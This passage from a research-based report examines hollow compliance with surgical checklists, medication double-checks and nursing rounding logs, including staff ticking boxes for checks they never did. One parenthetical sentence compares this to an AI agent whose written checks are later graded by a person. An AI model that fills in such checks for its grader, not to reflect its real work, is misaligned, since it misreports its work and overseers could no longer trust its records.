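*Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, which covered 166 non-emergency operations in 2016, found much less distraction. Observers saw at least one person actively distracted in 10.2% of the time-outs. The hospital had introduced an interactive electronic time-out to improve compliance and communication, which may have helped. But much of the difference between 10% and 93% is probably due to definitions, since someone quietly laying out instruments is not engaged but might not count as "actively distracted". Teams stopped ten of the time-outs (6%) over a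 safety concern, so at least some people were listening closely enough to act.

Møller and colleagues looked in Copenhagen for a link between how many of the items teams said and how much attention they paid, which would let an auditor infer one from the other. They found a clear link only at sign-out. At time-out, the association was weak enough to be due to chance. Riley and colleagues, however, found that 80.3% of staff stopped other activities when the team introduced itself, compared with 72% when it did not. Introductions may make staff more attentive, or conscientious teams may be more likely to introduce themselves.

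A formal pause does seem better than none. In *Information transfer in multidisciplinary operating room teams*, Cumin, Skilton and Weller (2017) put 20 six-person teams through two simulated operations each. Before each simulation, they gave every participant a clinically relevant fact that nobody else had, and afterwards they tested what people could recall. In 38% of the 234 instances, nobody mentioned the fact. When somebody mentioned it during a briefing, sign-in or time-out, an average of 2.3 colleagues were attentive, compared with 1.4 at other times, and the team was five times more likely to recall it. Even during these formal pauses, fewer than half of the other five people were visibly attentive on average.

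### Five seconds per item

The median time-out in Copenhagen lasted 0.7 minutes (42 seconds), or just over five seconds for each of the eight items on the list. The quickest took about 12 seconds, which would be a second and a half per item.

On average, though, these teams said fewer than four of the eight items, so they spent about 11 seconds on each one they did say. A short time-out can therefore mean that the team hurried or that it left items out, and the two can't be told apart by duration alone. The teams in Yoong and colleagues' study left out very little. They averaged 92 seconds for 19 items, or about five seconds per item, and a typical time-out was probably quicker, because a few long ones seem to have pulled up the average.

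Speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness. Five seconds is enough to confirm that a hernia is on the left, but hardly enough for a surgeon to explain what might go wrong, unless the surgeon expects no special problems. WHO's limit of one minute per phase allows only eight or nine seconds for each of the seven items in its time-out. Most of the 166 time-outs with the ten safety stops took less than a minute.

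The duration of a time-out may reflect a team's attitude more than how well the check works. According to *The surgical time-out*, teams that considered the time-out useful took longer over it. Their nurses also left the room less often during the operation to fetch instruments, a sign of better preparation. But the length of the time-out was not significantly related to the number of those trips. If duration mostly reflects attitude, requiring every time-out to last two minutes would probably not make the check work better.

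### Why the two failure rates can't be multiplied

A team that says 47% of the checklist items aloud, as in Copenhagen, and challenges 54% of the errors in those items, as in Mainz, would catch about 25% of all errors (0.47 × 0.54). This assumes that errors are equally likely in every item and that no errors are caught in items that nobody mentions.

The figure of 25% shows how quickly two moderate weaknesses can add up to a serious one, but it is not an estimate for any real hospital. It is too low for some errors and too high for others, mainly because teams don't skip items at random. The Mainz surgeons planted errors mostly in facts that teams nearly always say aloud. In Copenhagen, staff confirmed the patient and the operation at every time-out, the surgical site at 76%, and allergies at 82% of sign-ins. If we combine those rates with the Mainz results for each kind of error, a team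 would catch 67% of wrong names, 45% of wrong sides, 44% of wrong operations and 41% of wrong allergies. It would catch no errors in the patient's position, which nobody in Copenhagen mentioned at time-out.

Even the item-by-item figures are based on the assumptions that a Danish gynaecological team would object as often as a German paediatric one and that skipping items and failing to listen are unrelated. If the same careless teams do both, the errors will be concentrated in their operations, and an average will understate the risk to their patients. The 47% also excludes silent checks, some of which would catch a fault.

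### When two nurses check one dose

Hospitals rely on a similar multiplication when they require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. They reason that if each nurse misses one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) points out that this holds only if the two checks are independent. Two nurses on the same shift, with the same workload and the same confusing vial, are likely to make the same mistake.

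In an independent double-check, each nurse separately compares the drug, dose, calculation and patient with the prescription, and neither tells the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by saying, "This is five milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" The second nurse will then tend to see five milligrams of morphine.

Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University in Sydney and colleagues measured how often nurses check doses independently by observing 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of the doses required an independent double-check and that 1% of those received one. Of the 3,563 doses that required the check, nurses checked 36 independently and 3,296 with priming, and the remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none. The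 hospital's detailed policy, which included a flow chart, told nurses not to share information. A manager who asked only whether a second nurse had checked the dose would have found compliance of about 93%.

The double-checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. These rates are high partly because they include every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except late or early doses. So few doses went without a double-check that the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or a small harm.

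Double-checks seem to work better when nurses choose to do them. For another 1,577 doses the second check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. Error rates were 29 per 100 doses with the check and 37 without, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' experience and other factors. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to. But nurses may also have asked for a second check when they had time, since they were less likely to ask while juggling tasks.

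### Independence put to the test

The Sydney study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planted errors. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines, sometimes checking alone and sometimes checking independently with a partner, in random order. The simulations included 1,160 doses and 640 opportunities to detect an error.

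The table gives the share of errors detected. The last column shows the share two nurses would have caught if each had performed as well as a nurse working alone and their misses had been unrelated. Across all nurses, for example, one nurse working alone misses 33.7% of errors, so a second would miss 33.7% of those, leaving about 11% of all errors missed by both.

| Clinical experience | One nurse | Two nurses, checking independently | Two nurses, if misses were unrelated |
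|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Experienced nurses came close to what the multiplication predicts. Nurses with less than five years' experience fell far short of it and did no better with a partner (67%) than alone (73%), a difference small enough to be chance. Keeping the checks separate was evidently not enough to make them independent, because each nurse still knew that somebody else would be checking.

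Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. The researchers measured it by comparing how many errors a nurse caught when checking alone and when going first in a pair. Early-career nurses caught 26% more alone. Something similar may happen during a time-out, when half a dozen people share responsibility for noticing a mistake, although the Mainz study didn't test for it.

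### The case for ending mandatory double-checks

Westbrook argued in May 2026 that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The argument rests largely on the time the checks take and the disruption they cause. Each second check takes roughly six to nine minutes, and at one children's hospital the checks used about 300 nursing hours a day. Finding a second nurse also interrupts that nurse's work, and the patient may wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics. Westbrook considers independent checking unrealistic as a remedy, since nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they could not do it on a busy ward.

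Westbrook writes in the article that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This appears to describe how social loafing affected each nurse's own performance, because pairs together caught more errors than single nurses, 77.7% against 66.3%. The trial supports the view that a second check is expensive and unreliable, but not the idea that a second nurse makes errors more likely to get through.

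The best evidence on ending mandatory double-checks comes from a children's intensive care unit in the United States, which dropped them for high-risk medicines. Westbrook reports that errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. According to Patient Safety Solutions, nurses' support for single checks rose from 59% to 94%. However, the study counted only medication events that staff had reported, so it would have missed errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones a second check is supposed to find.

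The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit organisation, had answered an earlier form of the argument in 2019. It was responding to *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) that found insufficient evidence that double-checks lower error rates. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, ISMP objected that ten of the studies were of poor or fair quality and that six had measured only whether nurses did the checks. It also said that all seven studies that had compared errors found fewer with a double-check. The two sides seem to be using different standards. Koyama and colleagues looked for statistically significant effects in good studies and found one.

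ISMP wants hospitals to use independent double checks only for medicines where a mistake can kill, and it argues that a few well-placed checks will work better than many. In *Independent double checks*, ISMP accepts that hospitals often misuse the practice as a quick fix and that it is a fairly weak safeguard on its own. Its example of a failure comes from a simulation in which an inexperienced nurse suspected an error and a more senior colleague talked the nurse out of that suspicion.

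The 2026 trial partly supports both sides. Independent checks helped experienced nurses, as ISMP would expect, but the gain was uneven and the checks added about five minutes per set of medicines. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether a hospital can get busy staff to check independently, even for a short list of drugs, and whether the hospital or the nurse should decide when these checks are done. The Sydney figure of 1% is discouraging on the first point, though that hospital required double-checks for most medicines and so never tried ISMP's approach.

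Whether a check catches an error may also depend on the kind of check. Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes between comparing a prepared drug with the prescription, which takes attention but little thought, and judging whether the prescribed dose makes sense. A second nurse who only compares the drug's label with the prescription will not notice that the prescription itself is wrong, however carefully the nurse reads it.

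Hospitals in England are preparing to try single checks. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) describe a planned 12-month feasibility study in six clinical services across three National Health Service trusts. The services will change their policies and remove the electronic prompt for a second signature. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can ask for a "supported single check", in which they prepare the medicine alone but discuss one difficult point, such as a calculation, with a colleague. Cancer services are exempt because they have their own checking procedures. Fylan and colleagues also note that double-checks help to stop staff from stealing controlled drugs such as opioids. A second signature can do this even if the second nurse is a poor judge of the dose. The study has no randomised comparison group. It will test whether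 wards can make the change and whether the researchers can measure errors well enough to run a full trial.

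## Why boxes are ticked anyway

Most operating room staff seem to know how the checklist works. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a 2026 survey at Zhongshan hospitals in China, gave staff an average score of 76% for knowledge of the time-out but put its use at 45%. The researchers suspect that hierarchy and workflow keep staff from applying what they know.

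An explanation of a hollow tick must cover both why the team skipped the check or did it badly and why somebody then ticked the box instead of leaving it blank. Fourcade, Blache and colleagues (2012), in *Barriers to staff adoption of a surgical safety checklist*, collected evidence on both questions at 18 French cancer centres. They sampled 1,440 operations from January 2010, when a 22-item version of the checklist became compulsory in France, and asked staff what got in the way. On average, 90% of the patients' files at each centre contained a checklist, but only 61% contained one with every item ticked. Staff were evidently willing to leave boxes blank, at least in the first weeks.

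### No good moment for the sign-out

The time-out comes just before the surgeon cuts, when nearly everyone has to be in the room anyway. People are leaving by the sign-out, which is the main reason the sign-out so often failed in Basel.

The French forms were also least complete at the sign-out, which had five of the 22 items but 47% of the blanks. Staff left the average sign-out item blank on 9.5% of the forms, compared with 3.7% for a time-out item and 2.6% for a sign-in item. The item left blank most often required the surgeon and anaesthetist to draw up the postoperative orders together. Staff at ten of the 18 centres reported poor communication between the two at the end of an operation, because the surgeon might leave before the sign-out and the anaesthetist might return only after the wound was closed.

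Doing the sign-out at a different time doesn't necessarily help. Schwendimann and colleagues cite an English study in which, if the team waited until the wound was closed, the surgeon had often left, but if they did the sign-out earlier, the nurses had often not finished their final counts. Some items can't be checked properly at either time. At some French centres, tissue samples went to the laboratory during the operation, so nobody could check their labels at sign-out.

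Time pressure makes this worse. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (2026) reviewed 760 patient records and found that staff used the checklist significantly less during night shifts and in emergencies, and omitted the sign-out more often than any other phase. Staff are unlikely to value the checklist less at night, so the pattern suggests that workload matters, although night operations are also more likely to be emergencies. Use of the checklist peaked at 60% during the launch and then fell to 29%.

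### One nurse answers for the whole team

The checklist requires several people to speak, but usually one person fills in the form, and can do so even if the others don't take part. All 51 Canadians whom Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed in 2011 said that the nurses' workload had grown, largely because of the documentation. Many also said that staff were unsure who should lead the checklist, and that nurses lacked the confidence to lead it when surgeons resisted.

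Doctors may not notice when a checklist is hard to fit into the working day. *Surgical provider-reported reasons for utilization of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist*, a survey at a hospital in Ghana, found that nurses were almost 16 times as likely as surgeons and anaesthetists to report trouble fitting the checklist into their routine. The true ratio could be between about two and 118, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. Of all those surveyed, 98.9% considered the checklist necessary.

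For *Compliance with the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2013), Rydenfält, Johansson and colleagues filmed 24 operations at a Swedish county hospital. Surgeons and the anaesthesia team dominated the time-out, and the theatre nurses' review was among the items teams most often neglected. Team members introduced themselves in half the operations. Time-outs frequently went ahead without the whole team, according to a summary of the study by the US patient safety site PSNet, *Compliance with the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2014).

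Some forms don't allow a partly true answer. One Canadian anaesthetist described an electronic record with three boxes, presumably one for each phase of the checklist. If the team has covered most of a phase but the surgeon was absent, the nurse must either tick the box, which overstates what was done, or leave it blank, which understates it. A surgeon at another hospital pointed out that the record didn't show who had been present or whether anyone had asked about each component.

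### Items that repeat or do not fit

The most common complaint in France, at 16 of the 18 centres, was that the checklist duplicated existing checks. Staff already had procedures and forms for confirming identity, counting sponges and reporting adverse events. Eight centres found the yes/no answers ambiguous. A "yes" beside "allergies" might mean that the patient had an allergy or that somebody had asked. At nine centres, some items didn't make sense to staff, such as counting needles they had already dropped into a sealed disposal container. *Obstacles to using the safe surgery checklist* (Palm and Braut, 2024) reports that front-line staff in Norway also named the content of the list as an obstacle, along with unclear responsibility for using it.

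Repeated checks may explain why staff get irritated better than why they leave items blank. The patient's identity is perhaps the most repeated check in surgery, but French staff left it blank at sign-in on only seven of 1,299 forms. Repetition could still lead staff to tick boxes carelessly, because a nurse who remembers an earlier check may see no reason to do it again.

Rydenfält and colleagues offer a different explanation, that staff complete the checklist items they associate with risk. In the Swedish videos, teams did best on the patient's identity, the procedure and antibiotics. But they did badly on the site of incision, where a mistake can mean operating on the wrong side, so the explanation holds only if staff underrate that danger. Video can show which items a team leaves out, but the reasons are the researchers' interpretation, which they call only "plausible".

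Hospitals can remove checklist items that don't fit, and most of the Canadians said their hospitals had changed the list considerably. These changes often suited existing habits. A hospital might move an item out of the operating room or require fewer people to be present for it, which made the list easier to finish but removed some of the conversation it was supposed to start.

### Senior surgeons set the tone

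Turley and Brindle report that surgeons with more experience of the procedure were less likely to complete the checklist in the Belgian operating room with video recording. They argue that surgeons show everyone else how seriously to take it. The finding comes from one hospital, and experience may not be the cause. Experienced surgeons may, for example, take on different patients or work with colleagues who already know their plans.

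The French researchers spent 20 hours observing two centres with a similar mix of patients. One had complete checklists for 84% of operations and the other for 52%. The head surgeon at the second centre had attended the training but opposed the checklist because he or she thought "administrative tools" were unsuited to surgery. The surgeon's staff found the anaesthetist's measurements of checklist use "boring". Several of them also had no part in introducing the checklist, so the surgeon's opinion was not the only difference between the centres.

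Staff interviewed in Basel listed hubris and poor self-discipline among the obstacles to checklist compliance. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (2025), a Croatian study, reports that the main barriers in the researchers' earlier interviews were hierarchy within surgical teams and persistent logistical problems.

If a surgeon won't take part in the checklist, WHO allows the nurse to stop the operation. The nurse can also leave the boxes blank and explain this to a manager later, or tick them anyway.

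### Managers count ticks

One Canadian surgeon said that, even when the checklist has been skipped, "nurses are biased to mark it complete" because otherwise the manager will ask why the case went ahead. Other interviewees said that skipping the checklist itself had few or no consequences. At some hospitals, managers' audit reports were based on the nurses' own documentation. After a skipped check, a nurse who leaves the box blank may therefore have to answer questions that ticking it would probably have avoided.

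Staff at five of the French centres admitted that colleagues sometimes ticked unchecked items at the end of the day, purely to satisfy the management audit. Fourcade and colleagues call this "gaming". But in 20 hours observing two centres, they never saw anyone tick an item at the start or end of an operation without checking it, though they saw many items left blank and some answered by the wrong person. The two findings are compatible, since staff may behave better when watched, and the gaming may have happened at other centres or after the researchers had left.

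A hospital can also improve most of what it audits while staff still rarely say the steps aloud. *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance* (2025) describes an audit of 50 operations before and 50 after a training campaign at a teaching hospital. Teams performed a sign-out in 30% of operations before the campaign and 88% after it. They said the steps aloud in none of the operations before and 12% after. Documentation in the patient's file rose from 34% to 70%. The auditors measured speech as well as paperwork, so the choice of target doesn't explain the gap here. It was apparently much easier to persuade staff to go through the sign-out on paper than to say it aloud.

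None of these studies compares similar hospitals with and without audit targets. The claim that targets produce hollow ticks therefore depends on what staff say and on the incentives, both of which support it. Turley and Brindle add that the person who reports compliance in an administrative audit usually belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report a good result.

### Records written for a later reader

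Defensive documentation means records written mainly to protect the writer or the institution from blame, litigation or a failed inspection. These records can be accurate, as when a nurse visits a patient at three in the morning and correctly records the time in case the family complains. In ordinary record-keeping, the nurse might write the same words, but mainly so that the next shift knows when somebody last saw the patient.

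Fraud requires more than a defensive motive. The writer must know the entry is false and intend to deceive someone, usually for gain, as when a doctor bills for an examination that never took place.

The trouble with defensive records is that one form has to serve two readers who want different things. During an operation, the team needs to know what it still has to do, so a blank box is useful. An inspector or a court may read the same form months later to judge whether the team did its job, and to them the blank is evidence of a failure. A false tick deprives the team of a reminder, but the inspector usually can't tell it from a true one. Someone who worries mainly about the inspector has good reason to tick every box, and can do it whenever it is convenient, even before the check. (The written checks of an AI agent can have the same two readers, if the agent relies on them to decide what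 to do and a person later grades them.)

### Doctors' notes and the examinations they describe

Emergency doctors' notes can record much more than the doctors did. In 1995, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, introduced policies that tied payment to documentation. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared nine trainee doctors' notes with what the doctors did in 180 consultations. The doctors knew they were being watched and recorded, but thought the study was about how they used their time.

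A review of systems is a set of questions about symptoms in different parts of the body, such as the heart, lungs and skin. In a typical note, the doctor documented asking about 14 body systems, but the audio recording confirmed five. Across all the notes, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examination entries that described something they could have seen, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope.

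The first figure depends on how the researchers interpreted a stock phrase. In more than half of the notes, the doctor wrote that "all other" systems were negative, and the researchers took this to mean all 14. When they ignored the phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the remaining entries. The scoring otherwise favoured the doctors, because if a symptom could belong to more than one system, the researchers counted it in whichever way made the gap smaller.

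The unsupported entries were not spread evenly. The table shows how often observers had not seen an examination that the doctor documented.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
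| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

The doctors nearly always examined the part of the body the patient had come in about, and most of the unsupported entries concerned parts that probably mattered less. That is reassuring about the care, but the notes are still a problem because a later doctor who reads that the patient's throat was normal cannot tell that nobody looked.

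The study didn't test why this happened. Berdahl and colleagues suspect the payment rules and want insurers to stop rewarding long notes, but they collected no billing data. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure made a difference, and the same doctors behaved similarly at both. Software that fills in normal findings automatically is another likely cause, but the researchers could not separate its effect from other causes. Only twelve doctors took part, and three withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. The observers were not doctors and may have missed subtle examinations, or visits that took place while the observers were elsewhere.

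These notes are not clear examples of defensive documentation, because payment is a different motive from fear of blame. English nursing records provide better examples.

### The log of hourly rounds

In intentional rounding, a nurse visits each patient on a ward every hour or two, asks about a short list of needs and signs a log. Almost all English hospitals adopted it after a scandal at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where staff had left patients in soiled sheets and failed to help them eat. The prime minister, David Cameron, called for hourly rounds in January 2012, and a public inquiry recommended regular rounds the next year.

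For *Intentional rounding*, Leamy, Sims and colleagues (2023) followed 39 nurses through 240 rounds on six wards in three hospital trusts. The table shows the share of rounds in which they saw the nurse at least partly complete each step.

| Step | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| Recording the round in the log | 86% |
| Opening phrase and introduction | 53% |
| Checking the patient's position and comfort | 27% |
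| Asking about personal needs, such as the toilet | 26% |
| Asking about pain | 26% |
| Checking that belongings are within reach | 23% |
| Asking whether the patient needs anything else | 9% |
| Telling the patient when the nurse will return | 4% |

The gap between 86% and roughly a quarter probably exaggerates the problem. Nurses also talked to patients at other times, so they may already have known that a patient was comfortable. The protocol came from an American consultancy, and one of the three hospitals didn't require its nurses to ask about other needs. Nurses also thought that following a script at every visit would be bad care.

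Other observations are harder to excuse. The researchers saw nurses complete the log for patients who were asleep or away from their beds, and even for patients who were awake beside them but whom they had not spoken to. Some nurses wrote in the times of future visits and filled in the rest later, or entered a false time to make a visit fit its hourly slot. Six of the 33 ward nursing staff interviewed said they or their colleagues had completed the log before a round or without doing one.

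Senior managers' insistence on up-to-date logs added to the temptation to make false entries. After managers at one hospital told nurses to record the real time of each visit, staff there thought the logs became more accurate. This is only their impression, but it fits the idea that the pressure caused some of the false entries.

### How much of this is self-protection?

The rounding study has the most direct evidence of motive. All 17 senior nurses and 16 of the 33 ward staff said the main benefit of rounding was the written evidence. In *The delivery of compassionate nursing care in a tick-box culture*, Sims, Leamy and colleagues (2020) concluded from the interviews that staff valued the log mainly as protection for themselves. One nurse imagined a court case in which "at least you've got something to back you up". Staff believed the health regulator no longer required rounding, but they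 expected it to criticise a hospital without rounding if something went wrong. One senior nurse said it would take a brave person to stop rounding.

A record made to prove that care was given can still be true. One nurse told an interviewer that she would visit a patient even if she didn't have to sign, but that signing was a good way of showing she had. Another nurse said that colleagues recorded hourly checks of pressure areas, where bedsores form, that she knew they hadn't done. She called this "just a lie". Both nurses were probably thinking about a later reader, but only the second was describing hollow compliance.

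A wider group made similar complaints in *Identifying Safety Practices Perceived as Low Value* (Halligan, Janes and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 1,041 health workers in Britain and Australia. The researchers named one of their five themes "covering ourselves". A British respondent wrote that obsessive administration "does cover our backs" but took up time, and an Australian said that ticking a form let nurses "score 100% on the audits". But the survey asked people to name a safety practice that was a waste of time, so it was bound to collect grievances and can't show how common self-protection is as a motive.

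The idea that staff tick boxes on the surgical checklist to protect themselves is mostly an inference. The Canadian surgeon's remark about managers is one doctor's account of why nurses behave as they do. Nurses at some of the French centres worried that signing the checklist might make them legally responsible for other people's errors, but that fear could make them less willing to sign for a check that nobody did. None of these studies asked people why they had ticked a skipped item, or compared hospitals with different risks of blame. In Copenhagen, nurses seem to have ticked most of the sign-in items together or left a whole group blank. Habit and a quick way through the screen would explain that pattern as well as fear does.

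### The case for the paperwork, and for skipping some of it

Records are useful even when staff resent them. A nurse starting a shift needs to know what the previous nurse did, and a ward manager needs a way to supervise care that nurses have delegated to assistants. Some nurses said that a list of prompts helped temporary and newly qualified colleagues. One director of nursing described showing the rounding charts to a bereaved family before an inquest, which was a relief to both the director and the family.

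These are good reasons to keep accurate records and to worry about false ones. The bereaved family would have been badly misled if a nurse had filled in the charts in advance. Sims and colleagues found that few nurse managers relied on the rounding log alone when they answered a complaint. The managers read the whole patient record, so the log may protect staff less than they think. False entries also hide problems that a hospital could fix. Nurses at the trust that asked for real times wanted managers to see how often they could get to each patient.

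Skipping a check can also be sound judgement. Respondents to Halligan's survey objected to assessing the risk of falls in patients who were obviously unlikely to fall, and to waking people every hour by shining a light on them. An emergency doctor who doesn't look in the ears of a patient with stomach pain is probably using the time well. The usual counterargument is that people are bad at predicting which patient will be the exception. A senior nurse in the rounding study conceded that checking everyone was sometimes "overkill", but said that at least then "you will know that everybody got it".

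Staff who skip a check for a sensible reason have trouble recording it on a form that accepts only "yes" or "no", because "yes" is untrue and "no" looks like negligence. In May 2010, four months after making its checklist compulsory, the French health authority added a "not applicable" option to most items.

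## The growth of checklists and the evidence for checklist fatigue

Hospital staff must complete many checks besides the surgical checklist. There is good evidence that the number of checks tends to grow and that staff resent some of them. There is very little evidence that adding a checklist makes anyone do the existing ones worse, though many people in medicine believe that the growth makes staff careless.

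### Easy to add, hard to remove

New checks often come from investigations of errors, after which hospitals turn some of the investigators' recommendations into rules or forms. Halligan's doctoral thesis, *In the name of safety* (2023), describes how these have accumulated since reports on medical error made patient safety a political priority more than 20 years ago. Some of the new practices reduced infections, falls and drug errors. Hospitals introduced others with little evidence, and they rarely try to remove practices that new evidence has made outdated.

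The building industry has the same problem. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (AIHS, 2026), a news item from an Australian professional body, reports that firms often respond to a serious accident with a blanket requirement that also covers work where the risk doesn't exist. Sometimes a firm adds a check because nobody takes the existing one seriously. In *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), an employers' representative said that written safety instructions for some building work had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. The representative said everyone knew that workers weren't reading them, so workers also had to fill in a card about the same hazards.

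In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, David Provan (2020), a safety researcher and consultant, describes a company whose drivers had to write down their route and planned breaks before a journey and get a manager to sign the form. A few years later the company installed devices that let an operations centre follow every vehicle around the clock, but the drivers kept filling in the form. When Provan asked why, the company conceded that it probably didn't need the form any more.

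Provan thinks people hesitate to remove safety forms because anyone who questions one seems not to care about safety. They also fear being blamed if an accident follows. The English nurse who thought it would take a brave person to stop hourly rounding had the same worry. Nobody will investigate the few minutes a useless form takes from each member of staff, but a manager who drops the form may have to explain the next accident.

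People may also not think of removing safety rules. *Is the addition bias affecting your safety management*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, describes experiments published in *Nature*. In one, participants had to make a grid pattern symmetrical, and 78% added squares although they could have removed some. Nobody would have blamed them for removing squares, so fear of blame can't fully explain why safety rules accumulate.

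### Safety clutter and its sources

Safety clutter is the accumulation of procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make work safer. Provan and Drew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University, helped to coin the term in 2018. They attribute it to duplication, generalisation and over-specification.

Duplication means that two activities do the same job. Australian hospital staff, for example, complain of entering the same information on paper and in an electronic system. Generalisation extends a requirement beyond the cases it suits, as when a hospital requires two nurses to check most medicines, not just the few that can easily kill. Over-specification means spelling out more than the task needs. For example, perfusionists run the heart-lung machine during surgery, and one of them, Datt (2024), asks in *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue*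 why their checklist needs an item about restocking the cart.

Rae says on the podcast that if two activities perform the same function, "at least one out of the two is going to be unnecessary". This is true of duplicate forms but not of deliberate repetition, such as confirming a patient's identity twice. A list of a hospital's procedures doesn't show which repetitions are clutter and which are safeguards.

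### What staff call a waste of time

Halligan and colleagues looked for clutter by surveying the people who do the work about what wastes their time. The 526 respondents in the United Kingdom gave 663 answers, and the 515 in Australia gave 731. The researchers removed answers that did not name a safety practice or were too vague, such as "ticking boxes". This left about 340 answers from the United Kingdom and 460 from Australia, which they sorted into categories.

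| Rank | United Kingdom | Answers | Australia | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paperwork | 73 | Paperwork | 196 |
| 2 | Duplication | 43 | Mandatory training | 40 |
| 3 | Intentional rounding | 27 | Duplication | 34 |
| 4 | Incident reporting | 25 | Tasks that other staff should do | 25 |

Hourly rounding was among the four most common complaints only in the United Kingdom. Some Australians objected to filling in the rounding log, but the researchers counted this as paperwork. The most common British example of duplication was double-checking medicines.

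Staff complained about checklists in 20 of the Australian answers, or about 4%, compared with 82 for written assessments of a patient's risks and 32 for records that prove staff gave care. This suggests that staff who complain about safety paperwork usually mean something other than a checklist. It doesn't rule out checklist fatigue, since most respondents probably never use a surgical checklist and each person named only one or two things.

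The survey can't show which practices are useless. Halligan and colleagues recruited many of the respondents through Facebook and Twitter, and they concede that people may have named tasks they merely dislike. Staff can be right, though. Australian respondents often named the Waterlow score, which estimates a patient's risk of pressure sores. A review found only two suitable studies of such scores, and the scores didn't prevent significantly more sores than nurses' own judgement in either study. But the training that Australian respondents most often called useless was in hand hygiene, and good training does improve hand hygiene, which reduces infections. The researchers want hospitals to keep that training but make it less tedious.

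Staff also can't see the accidents that a practice prevents. A nurse who assesses 200 patients for fall risk may remember filling in 200 forms and never seeing a patient fall, whether or not the forms helped. To find out if they did, a hospital would have to stop using the form for some patients and compare how often each group fell.

### Attempts to remove checks

Few researchers have done this. In her thesis, Halligan chose rounding and double-checking from the survey's most common complaints and interviewed 16 nurse managers about what would make it hard to stop these practices. She then held five workshops in which staff, patients and unpaid carers designed a way to help nurses give up one form of double-checking. The thesis does not include a test of the design on a ward.

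Shamsan, Bravington and colleagues (2025) searched more than 14,000 articles and found 29 studies of hospitals that had tried to remove safety practices. Most dealt with practices that national guidelines already discouraged, such as restraining patients, secluding them or monitoring their hearts continuously. Fewer dealt with paperwork, such as parts of a falls assessment. According to the preliminary results, most of the hospitals reduced the practice, but the unintended effects included longer stays and more patients leaving against medical advice. Restraining a patient is so different from filling in a form that these results provide almost no evidence about whether hospitals can safely drop checklists.

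A de-cluttering project in Bradford, England, may eventually provide better evidence. In the public appeal *Is it keeping you safe, or just routine?*, Rich asks patients and staff for examples of safety practices that seemed unnecessary, which the team will use to plan its research. The team has not yet reported removing any practices. Rich notes that many people feel safer when staff do more checks, so a hospital that drops a check may have to reassure its patients as well as its managers.

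Construction firms have no better evidence. Lim and colleagues write that nobody has tested what happens when a firm removes supposed clutter, and they warn that firms could remove something that protects workers. CSRA, a research group at the University of Colorado, plans field experiments to fill this gap. Its project description, *Decluttering Safety*, promises evidence that companies can cite when "daring to remove something".

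The largest removal of requirements so far comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States. AHA's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025) reports that the commission removed 714 requirements from its hospital programme. Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, says that the commission checked every standard to see whether it was redundant or obsolete, and cut the total from 1,551 to 774 from January 2026. The commission had already dropped 400 other requirements in 2023, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*.

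Hospital staff may not notice much difference. AHE, an association for managers of hospital cleaning services, told its members that the standards only seem to have been reduced, because the commission had consolidated them to match federal requirements. Even when an accreditor does drop a standard, the forms a hospital created to meet it remain until someone at the hospital withdraws them.

### Four claims behind one phrase

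Concern about checklist fatigue dates back to at least 2006, when Hales and Pronovost warned that as checklists multiply, staff may see them as an obstacle to getting work done on time. The term itself was in use by 2015, when Grigg put it in the title of an article about designing better checklists. *No signs of check-list fatigue* (Timm-Holzer, Tschan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to these two articles and cites Grigg for the point that staff faced with several checklists can feel over-regulated and become complacent about them or even hostile.

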